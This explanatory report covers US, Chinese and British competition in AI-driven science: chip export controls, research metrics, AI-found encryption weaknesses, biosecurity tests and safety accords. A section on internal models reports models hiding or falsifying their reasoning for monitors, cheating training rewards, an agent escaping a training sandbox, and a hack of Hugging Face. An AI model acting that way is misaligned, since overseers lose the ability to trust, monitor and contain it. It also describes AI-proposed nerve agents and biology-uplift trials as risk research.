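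But many scientists don't need the strongest model. An Ohio State University team led by Sun Huan tested China's DeepSeek-R1 on tasks from real papers in fields such as computational chemistry. The model matched OpenAI's o1 at about a thirteenth of the cost, Goodrich reports. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a Chinese model can be a sensible choice even for an American laboratory. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete in different ways from the Americans, and price seems to be one of them.

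The gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and counts the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news service Sunmedia (2026). Sunmedia also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total performance. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

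The gap looks smaller in Chinese figures. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. This gives the United States a lead of about two to one, compared with seven to one in Epoch's estimate. Wu was apparently counting all computing, while Epoch counts only AI chips. Epoch's measure is better for judging who can train and run the strongest models, though Wu's may be more relevant to a chemist whose simulations run on ordinary processors.

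Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about a quarter, more than twice China's share.

China has plenty of electricity but not enough good chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country and can supply its AI computers with up to 286 megawatts. But Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028 and blame US export controls for Huawei's weaker chips.

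### How the chip controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send powerful AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips that other countries make with American technology. They would achieve little if they covered only chips made in the US, because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips.

Washington has since loosened the controls and tightened them again:

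- **December 2025.** President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is powerful but a generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS began judging applications case by case in January.
- **July 2026.** More Chinese buyers had licences, but Nvidia had delivered hardly any chips, reports Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.
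- **August 2026.** The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing was by then restricting imports too, and most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the terms).
- **November 2026.** Nvidia disclosed that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and had then stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

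On 19 November BIS closed most of another route to restricted chips. Chinese companies had been renting the chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use the computing power without bringing the chips into China. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H200:

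1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is about a seventh of the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI, which uses chips of the same generation. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass chips on. Shipments to American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

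Smuggling weakens the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more than five times the capacity of Horinger. If the estimate is right, Epoch's 10% may be too low, because customs records would probably show a smuggled chip in the country where it first arrived.

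The chip controls hold back some kinds of Chinese science more than others. They matter most for training frontier models and for running thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They matter much less to a group that needs a few hundred chips to train a model of atoms, and they don't slow experiments in a furnace or clinical trials. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has trained a trillion-parameter scientific model despite them. Nobody has measured how many discoveries the controls have prevented.

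Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply.

### Why one study puts China first

The best-known evidence for a Chinese lead is the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence in science* (2025), which concludes that China has overtaken the United States and the European Union in the output, novelty and impact of AI-driven research.

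*Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2025) examined about 3 million papers from 2000 to 2022 in 80 fields, ranging from cancer imaging to project management. About 35% of the papers involved AI.

To measure novelty, the team looked at the words in each title and abstract. A paper scored as novel if it introduced a word, a phrase, a pair of words or a pair of phrases that no earlier paper had used, provided that at least one later paper used it again. A fifth measure compared the whole text with papers from the previous five years:

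distance = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier paper

If the closest earlier paper has a similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.1. To measure impact, the team counted citations and checked whether each paper was among the most cited in its field that year.

AI papers did better on all of these measures. Their odds of introducing a new word were about 8% higher than those of other papers, and their odds of reaching the top 1% by citations were about 40% higher. Bianchini and colleagues describe this as a correlation, since inventive teams may be quicker to adopt AI.

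The case for China is strongest on output and citations. By the end of the period, China had passed both the United States and the EU in the number of AI papers, and from 2020 it also had the most AI papers in the top 1%. The European Commission (2024) found that China's share of the top 1% of papers in all of science had also recently overtaken the American share.

The claim about novelty is weaker than it sounds. The team didn't directly compare Chinese AI papers with American ones. It compared AI papers with other papers within each region, and found the biggest difference in China. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

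| | AI papers with a new phrase | Other papers with a new phrase | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10% | 5% | 2.1 |
| United States | 12% | 8% | 1.6 |

In this example, AI makes more difference in China, but American AI papers are more often novel. China might be ahead on both measures in the real figures, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it is.

New words are also an imperfect sign of new ideas. Two of the team's examples, DeepDTA and ClassyFire, are names of computer programs. Bianchini and colleagues say further research must establish whether China's gains reflect real breakthroughs or mainly the volume of its research. The German broadcaster DW is more sceptical and argues that central control leaves many Chinese fields short of groundbreaking work.

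China also ranks first in studies of papers about AI itself, rather than papers that use AI in other sciences. A July 2025 report by the research technology company Digital Science found that China published about as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the EU combined. China's papers attracted over 40% of the world's citation attention, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. The same report counted 30,000 AI researchers in China, far more than in any rival country (Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025)).

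### How both countries can be first

China can lead in AI research papers while American companies solve all the famous mathematical problems. The Commission's data end in 2022, before today's models existed, and the first of the big mathematical results came in May 2026.

The two kinds of evidence also cover different groups of researchers. The Commission counted millions of papers, many from universities and hospitals, where a useful study may need only a modest model and a good set of scans. The mathematical results came from two companies with the strongest models and enough computing power to run them at enormous scale. A country can have many more university and hospital researchers than its rivals without having any company like these.

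A count of papers like the Commission's would also have missed some American successes. Levent Alpöge released the most famous AI discovery of 2026, his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as computer code and published no ordinary paper.

The mathematical results are better evidence of who has the best AI for making discoveries, because they are recent and experts had tried these problems for decades. They are weak evidence of who uses AI best in medicine or materials. China's large number of capable researchers may matter more in those fields, since people still have to run most of the experiments.

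### Why the money doesn't give a ranking

The US figure of $5 billion and the British figure of £137 million don't measure the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show that the United States spends many times more than Britain on AI for science.

The American total combines existing work and unapproved budgets across many agencies. The British figure covers one strategy over four years and leaves out Sovereign AI and the cost of the public supercomputers.

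Which country spends more per person depends on which spending one counts. The $5 billion comes to about $15 for each American, while £137 million is about £2 for each person in Britain. Counting the £1.6 billion that Britain's main research funder plans to spend on AI of all kinds raises the British figure to about £23 instead. Neither comparison is fair, and much of the £1.6 billion has nothing to do with science.

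The totals also change quickly. In late 2025, Republic of Science noted that the British strategy came with real funding while the American order had almost none, but eight months later the White House had its $5 billion.

China publishes no comparable total, and its spending passes through ministries, academies, provinces and cities. Some of this spending is public. According to Goodrich, a national fusion energy programme has budgeted over $160 million for research that includes using AI to control the hot gas inside a reactor. Adding up such programmes would include a lot of research that has little to do with AI and miss whatever local governments don't announce.

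Spending would be easier to compare if each country reported what it actually paid out in a given year for data, computing, laboratories and people.

### Discoveries with more than one nationality

Any national score depends on rules for assigning results to countries, and reasonable rules give different winners.

Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. AlphaFold is British and the laboratory's models make Britain a leader in frontier AI if work is credited by location, but all of this work is American if it is credited by ownership.

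**Papers with authors in two countries.** Hao and colleagues, who studied 41 million papers, worked in Chicago and Beijing. If a paper has three authors in Beijing and one in Chicago, one common method credits each country with a whole paper, and another credits China with 0.75 of a paper and the United States with 0.25. Bianchini and colleagues used fractions, which at least avoids counting a paper twice. How to credit joint papers is a large problem because China was the main AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the EU in 2024.

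Some mathematicians' work is hard to credit to one country. Hong Wang grew up in China and was working at New York University when she and Joshua Zahl, of the University of British Columbia, proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. That proof could be credited to China, the United States or Canada. E Weinan earned his doctorate in California, taught at Princeton for 25 years and is now central to China's AI for science. A count by employer would credit his Princeton work to the United States and his current work to China.

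Open models make it harder to credit a discovery to one country. Anyone can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, so researchers in Ohio could make a discovery with Chinese software. China's ScienceOne can likewise use AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed in London. A country that gives a good model away may speed up its rivals' research as much as its own.

Some comparisons are still straightforward. The United States clearly has more AI computing power than China, for example. But the rule for assigning AI work to a country should suit the purpose of the comparison. Location is a sensible guide to where the jobs and expertise are. Ownership matters more for who could withdraw a model or decide what it works on next, and by ownership Google DeepMind is American. A single overall score for each country would hide these choices.

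### Is Britain in the same contest?

The United States and China are both trying to lead across the whole of science, with their own models, computers and laboratories, while Britain has chosen to specialise. Britain's best public AI computer ranked 11th in the world in late 2025, when American national laboratories held the first three places.

The British government could fairly call its drugs mission a success if scientists in Britain, with help from an American model, had a medicine ready for trials within 100 days by 2030. The White House would probably see the same result as a defeat if it had to rely on a Chinese model to get it.

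Britain can do well in this narrower contest. OpenBind's data on drug molecules could become the best of their kind even if Britain doesn't have the most chips or researchers. That success would barely show up in a league table, because the data would mainly improve other countries' models.

Google DeepMind's staff in London compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Britain has some of the expertise that the larger contest requires.

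## Why is AI-made discovery treated as strategic competition, and does the argument hold?

Governments compete to make discoveries with AI because they expect those discoveries to bring economic and military power and don't want to depend on a rival for them. The argument holds for a few discoveries that a country can use in secret, such as a way to break codes. It is much weaker for most of science, because researchers publish their results and the gains go to whoever uses them best.

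### What each government wants

In the order that began the Genesis Mission, President Trump said America was in a race for "global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, has since added a defensive reason. In a statement with two other agencies on 2 December 2026, it called American leadership "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure".

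China's leaders talk more about self-reliance. They want China to be a science and technology power by 2035 that doesn't need foreign suppliers for its most important technologies. American chip controls have given them a good reason to want this by showing how quickly another government can cut off a supply.

British ministers also worry about depending on technology built overseas, but they don't expect to replace it all. They want Britain to be a partner that other countries can't easily do without.

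These aims conflict less than talk of a race suggests. Only one country can dominate a technology, but if China made its own chips and Britain secured reliable access to good models, the United States would lose little more than some customers.

### From faster science to a race

The case for competing has four steps:

1. AI speeds up discovery.
2. Discovery brings economic and military power.
3. The country that discovers something first keeps an advantage.
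4. So a state should try to outrun its rivals.

The evidence that AI speeds up discovery is good in mathematics but still thin in most other fields. Laboratories and supercomputers take years to build, however, so a government that waited for better evidence before spending billions might start too late. Mathematics alone also matters to national security, because encryption depends on it.

Some discoveries bring power, but most don't. Nobody has a military use for the Riemann hypothesis, and some economists doubt that a shortage of ideas is holding back growth. The usual reply is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or was likely to for many years. By the late 1970s, number theory was the basis of a new kind of encryption. This unpredictability is a good reason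 to support a wide range of research, but it gives a government no way to choose which theorem to prove before China does.

### Does being first last?

The claim that the first discoverer keeps an advantage is the weakest part of the argument. Once a proof is published, anyone can use it, and theorems can't be patented. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on a tool that its rival OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier, in an announcement that a competitor in Beijing could also have read.

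The country that manufactures a new material cheaply may gain more than the one that discovered it. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan developed the lithium-ion battery, and Sony began selling it in 1991. Chinese companies now make most of the world's supply. Patents let inventors charge for their work, but they expire after about 20 years, while the manufacturing country still has its factories, suppliers and skilled workers.

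The Manhattan Project is a poor example of a country gaining an advantage by making a discovery first. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938 and published their result within weeks. The United States used it to build a bomb, and Germany never did. Secrecy then helped the United States keep its lead for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from spies. That lead mattered, but a lead in AI may be much shorter.

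A country can also keep a discovery secret and gain little from it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, worked out a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ told hardly anyone about it until 1997. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method independently in 1977 and published it, and an industry grew up around their version.

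These examples may make secrecy look worse than it is, because people only hear about secrets that came out. A government that had been reading its rivals' messages for 20 years, for example, wouldn't announce it.

### Why encryption depends on unsolved mathematics

Encryption is the best case for competing in secret. Much of the internet uses public-key encryption, which depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. For example, multiplying the primes 59 and 71 to get 4,189 takes a few seconds, but finding those primes from 4,189 takes longer because the obvious method is to try one prime after another. In RSA, the best-known system, the product of the two primes typically has 617 digits. A bank can publish this product so that anyone can encrypt a message to the bank, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it.

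Nobody has proved that there is no fast way to find two primes from their product. Such a proof would also show that P and NP are different, since anyone can quickly check a proposed pair of primes by multiplying them. But even if P and NP are different, finding the primes could still be one of the easier problems in NP. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) says public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions".

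The main evidence that these problems are hard is that experts have worked on them for decades without finding a fast method. But experts had also spent decades on several of the problems that AI solved in 2026, so a long record of human failure is weaker evidence of difficulty than it was a few years ago.

A way to break encryption is worth more if nobody else knows about it, because people start replacing a code once they learn it is weak. Even then, the attacker can still decrypt messages collected earlier, since new encryption protects only new messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

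### What Anthropic published

Two sets of findings came out within a week of each other, and many people confused them. The first was a collection of papers that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 about post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to resist future quantum computers. A large quantum computer could quickly factor the numbers used in RSA encryption, so the US standards body NIST has approved replacements that rely on different mathematics, including ML-KEM.

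ML-KEM depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points. On graph paper, it is easy to find the corner nearest to a pencil mark. Nobody knows how to find the nearest point quickly in a grid that has hundreds of dimensions and is described in an unhelpful way.

Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some of these lattice problems whose running time grows more slowly than experts had expected as the problems get bigger. That doesn't mean it is faster for the sizes people use. Here is an invented example, with *n* for the size of the problem:

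| *n* | Old method: 2ⁿ steps | New method: 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁷²⁸ |

The new method is far worse at the smallest size and far better at the largest, though no computer could finish any of these calculations.

For the standards in use, Anthropic's algorithm is like the new method in the top row. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the algorithm needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. It would also need a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist. The group expects someone to improve the algorithm soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten real systems. It recommends that everyone keep moving to the new standards, and that NIST approve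 more systems based on different mathematics in case one fails. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards.

Anthropic had shown the results to some of these cryptographers two weeks before publishing them, and had published earlier findings in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses, because the world is still choosing its new encryption.

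Publishing worked well here. Outsiders could assess the lattice results within two weeks, and the weakness in HAWK became known while HAWK was still only a candidate. China can read these papers too, but can't do much with them except avoid a weak system.

### What the companies have kept secret

The second set of findings is secret and concerns encryption. The NSA and its partner agencies said on 2 December that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Register, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), reported that British officials had also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

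On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods.

Nobody has officially named the affected systems. Officials and companies also haven't explained whether the discoveries break these systems or only make them somewhat weaker than experts thought (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the main guesses. The best-informed guess may come from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing. He advises people to assume that RSA and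 elliptic-curve encryption, the other main system on the web, are both affected. This advice is cautious and doesn't confirm that either is broken.

What happened in private is less certain still:

- VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He doesn't name his sources. He also reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.
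- Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story with two anonymous sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency is also said to be considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at any important finding.

The NSA disputes these reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

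### Can the United States keep this lead?

Finding the weaknesses first gave the United States an advantage. It could start fixing them in its own systems before an enemy knew they existed, or use them to read other countries' messages. If a Chinese company had found them first, China would have had the same choice.

The lead probably won't last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third could too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't.

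That may be a little too confident. Even if China's general models are only 90 days behind, China could take longer to reach this particular result, especially if the work needs computing power it lacks. Secrecy could therefore preserve a lead for longer than the 90-day estimate suggests.

But repairs are also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Sabin reports that Google recommended in March that everyone finish by 2029. Most organisations will find the move harder than an AI company does, because some equipment can't be updated and has to be replaced. If China really is about three months behind, it could find the weaknesses long before most American banks and hospitals have finished.

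Secrecy also makes repairs harder, because engineers who don't know which systems are weak can't easily decide what to replace first. Publishing every detail would be worse while the weak systems are still in use. The sensible compromise is to publicly name the systems to replace and keep the methods secret. The government and the companies have told people to move to post-quantum encryption but haven't said which of today's systems are weak.

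In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption, and eventually failed. The reported proposals would probably be harder to enforce, because knowledge is more difficult to contain than a product, and they would cover research that has not yet produced results rather than existing software.

### Who gets to use the models

A country can publish a discovery and still keep the model that made it. The model could be a longer-lasting advantage than any one result, because it can make more discoveries. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist at Tsinghua University, says American companies limit Chinese scholars' access to their models.

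Governments may add their own restrictions. The proposals Reuters describes would limit what commercial users can do with AI in cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening their safeguards against such use. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but doesn't name them.

These limits set Chinese mathematicians back, but probably by months rather than years, since they can download Chinese models that are not far behind. Limits based on nationality could also hurt the country that imposes them. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and one of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

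Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees code-breaking research, but he calls encryption "a little bit of special case". He is right to treat it as an exception. An attack on encryption is valuable because other people don't know about it, but a cancer drug can't help patients if it is kept secret. A government that applied the same rules to chemistry or medicine would lose most of the benefit of the research it was protecting.

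### Does a lead grow by itself?

The best argument for racing is that AI now helps with AI research. The country with the best model can use it to build a better one, so a small lead might become too large to close.

Suppose two countries improve in exactly the same way, but one is always three months behind. The leader's advantage is:

leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

where *L* is the length of the lead and *D* is the time ability takes to double. If ability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times. The follower never falls further behind in time, but the same delay costs it more and more as progress speeds up.

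The three-month figure describes how fast the best models improved at choosing experiments in the *TasteVal* tests. But getting twice as good at that one skill doesn't make AI research as a whole twice as fast, because researchers still need chips to run the experiments.

Following is also easier than leading, because a follower can read what the leader publishes, and knowing that something is possible saves it from wasting years on the wrong problem. American companies have had the strongest models for years, yet Chinese models are still only months behind, although a few months now mean more than they used to. If a lead in AI grew quickly by itself, the gap should be far larger by now.

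Compounding could give the United States a lasting lead in software and mathematics, but nobody has shown that it has. It would help much less with materials or medicines, where experiments and trials limit how fast work can go.

### Is it a race at all?

Some people think governments are wrong to call this a race. A race has one finish line and one winner, but Brookings describes China as running several races at once, and Britain competes in only a few areas. If rentosertib, a drug tested in China, turns out to slow lung disease, American patients will benefit and Americans won't have lost anything.

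Talk of a race can also lead governments into one, because each can treat its rival's reaction as proof that it was right to compete. CSIS gives China's progress as one reason for the Genesis Mission, and Chinese planners can in turn cite Genesis as a reason to spend more.

Describing science as a competition can help fund it. Competition with the Soviet Union persuaded Congress to pay for a lot of good science, and keeping up with China is probably an easier argument for funding than understanding protein folding. Some of the competition is also real. If one side stopped looking for weaknesses in encryption, it couldn't rely on the other to do the same.

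But it doesn't follow that a state should try to be first in every field. In many, it could do as well by quickly applying other people's discoveries, which takes factories, hospitals and trained engineers. For example, any country can now use ML-KEM to protect its future messages, even if it has no model that could have found the secret weaknesses in encryption that ML-KEM repairs. Researchers working mostly in Europe designed the system that became ML-KEM, and NIST chose it through an open international competition.

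## What dangers does the competition create, and what limits have been agreed?

Competition adds to three dangers. AI that helps design medicines can also help make weapons, companies may use powerful models before anyone has shown they are safe, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The limits that companies and governments agreed in autumn 2026 are voluntary, and hardly any apply to scientific research.

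### Medicines and poisons

Software that designs medicines has to predict which molecules are poisonous so that it can avoid them. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had their software search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making a molecule is usually much harder than proposing one.

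AI companies test their models for this kind of help and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemistry and biology, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly distinguished between helping novices make known threats and helping experts create new ones.

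Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Companies also mark their own tests, and a company that judges its model to be over a threshold has to spend time on safeguards while its rivals carry on.

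*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

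Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and generally got further through each task. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

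The trial also used models available in mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. GPT-6.2 can now design proteins that bind to their targets, so wrong DNA sequences are probably a smaller obstacle than they were. The trial is better evidence that laboratory work takes practical skill, which a beginner doesn't gain by using a more capable model. A trained biologist already has that skill, and an automated laboratory might supply it.

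### Using models before they are shown to be safe

Companies often use their strongest models themselves without releasing them. For example, an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, because the models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some models have hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

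Part of the cause is reinforcement learning, because as models get more capable, they get better at earning its rewards by cheating. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down even when this is costly. Anthropic is right about internal use, since unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

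The employees are anonymous, but OpenAI has confirmed part of the problem. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Rivalry makes companies hurry, as OpenAI's rush to solve the Navier–Stokes problem showed, though that doesn't mean the work was unsafe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks worse (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

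But companies can still choose to slow down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could get longer.

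The evidence about governments is mixed. President Trump set a tight deadline for the Genesis platform, but his administration has reportedly held back several models from release.

### How secrecy slows correction

METR, an American organisation that assesses the risks of AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't argue for a better one without seeing the evidence.

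Secrecy also keeps useful results from others, as with the withheld discoveries about encryption. Models could be withheld too. Some people who spoke to Mills want the companies to keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders products for science and mathematics instead. A university might then be able to buy an answer but not query the model that found it.

Some secrecy is sensible. Nobody should publish a recipe for a dangerous virus, and a stolen model could be misused. Hiding evidence about safety to keep a competitor from learning from it is harder to defend.

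### The White House accord

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists under the name SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed on dates in December:

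- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form a team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has found anything. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

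### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said there that the United States opposes global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

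The two sides describe the outcome of the talks differently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so it is safest to treat it as one official's account.

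### A limit on how capable models can get

OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to build models above a certain level of ability until they can show their safeguards are good enough. Its chief scientist suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text (Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

A model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

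perplexity = *e*^loss

Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

Comparing companies is hard because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. A model that splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2, although it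 predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per letter would solve this problem.

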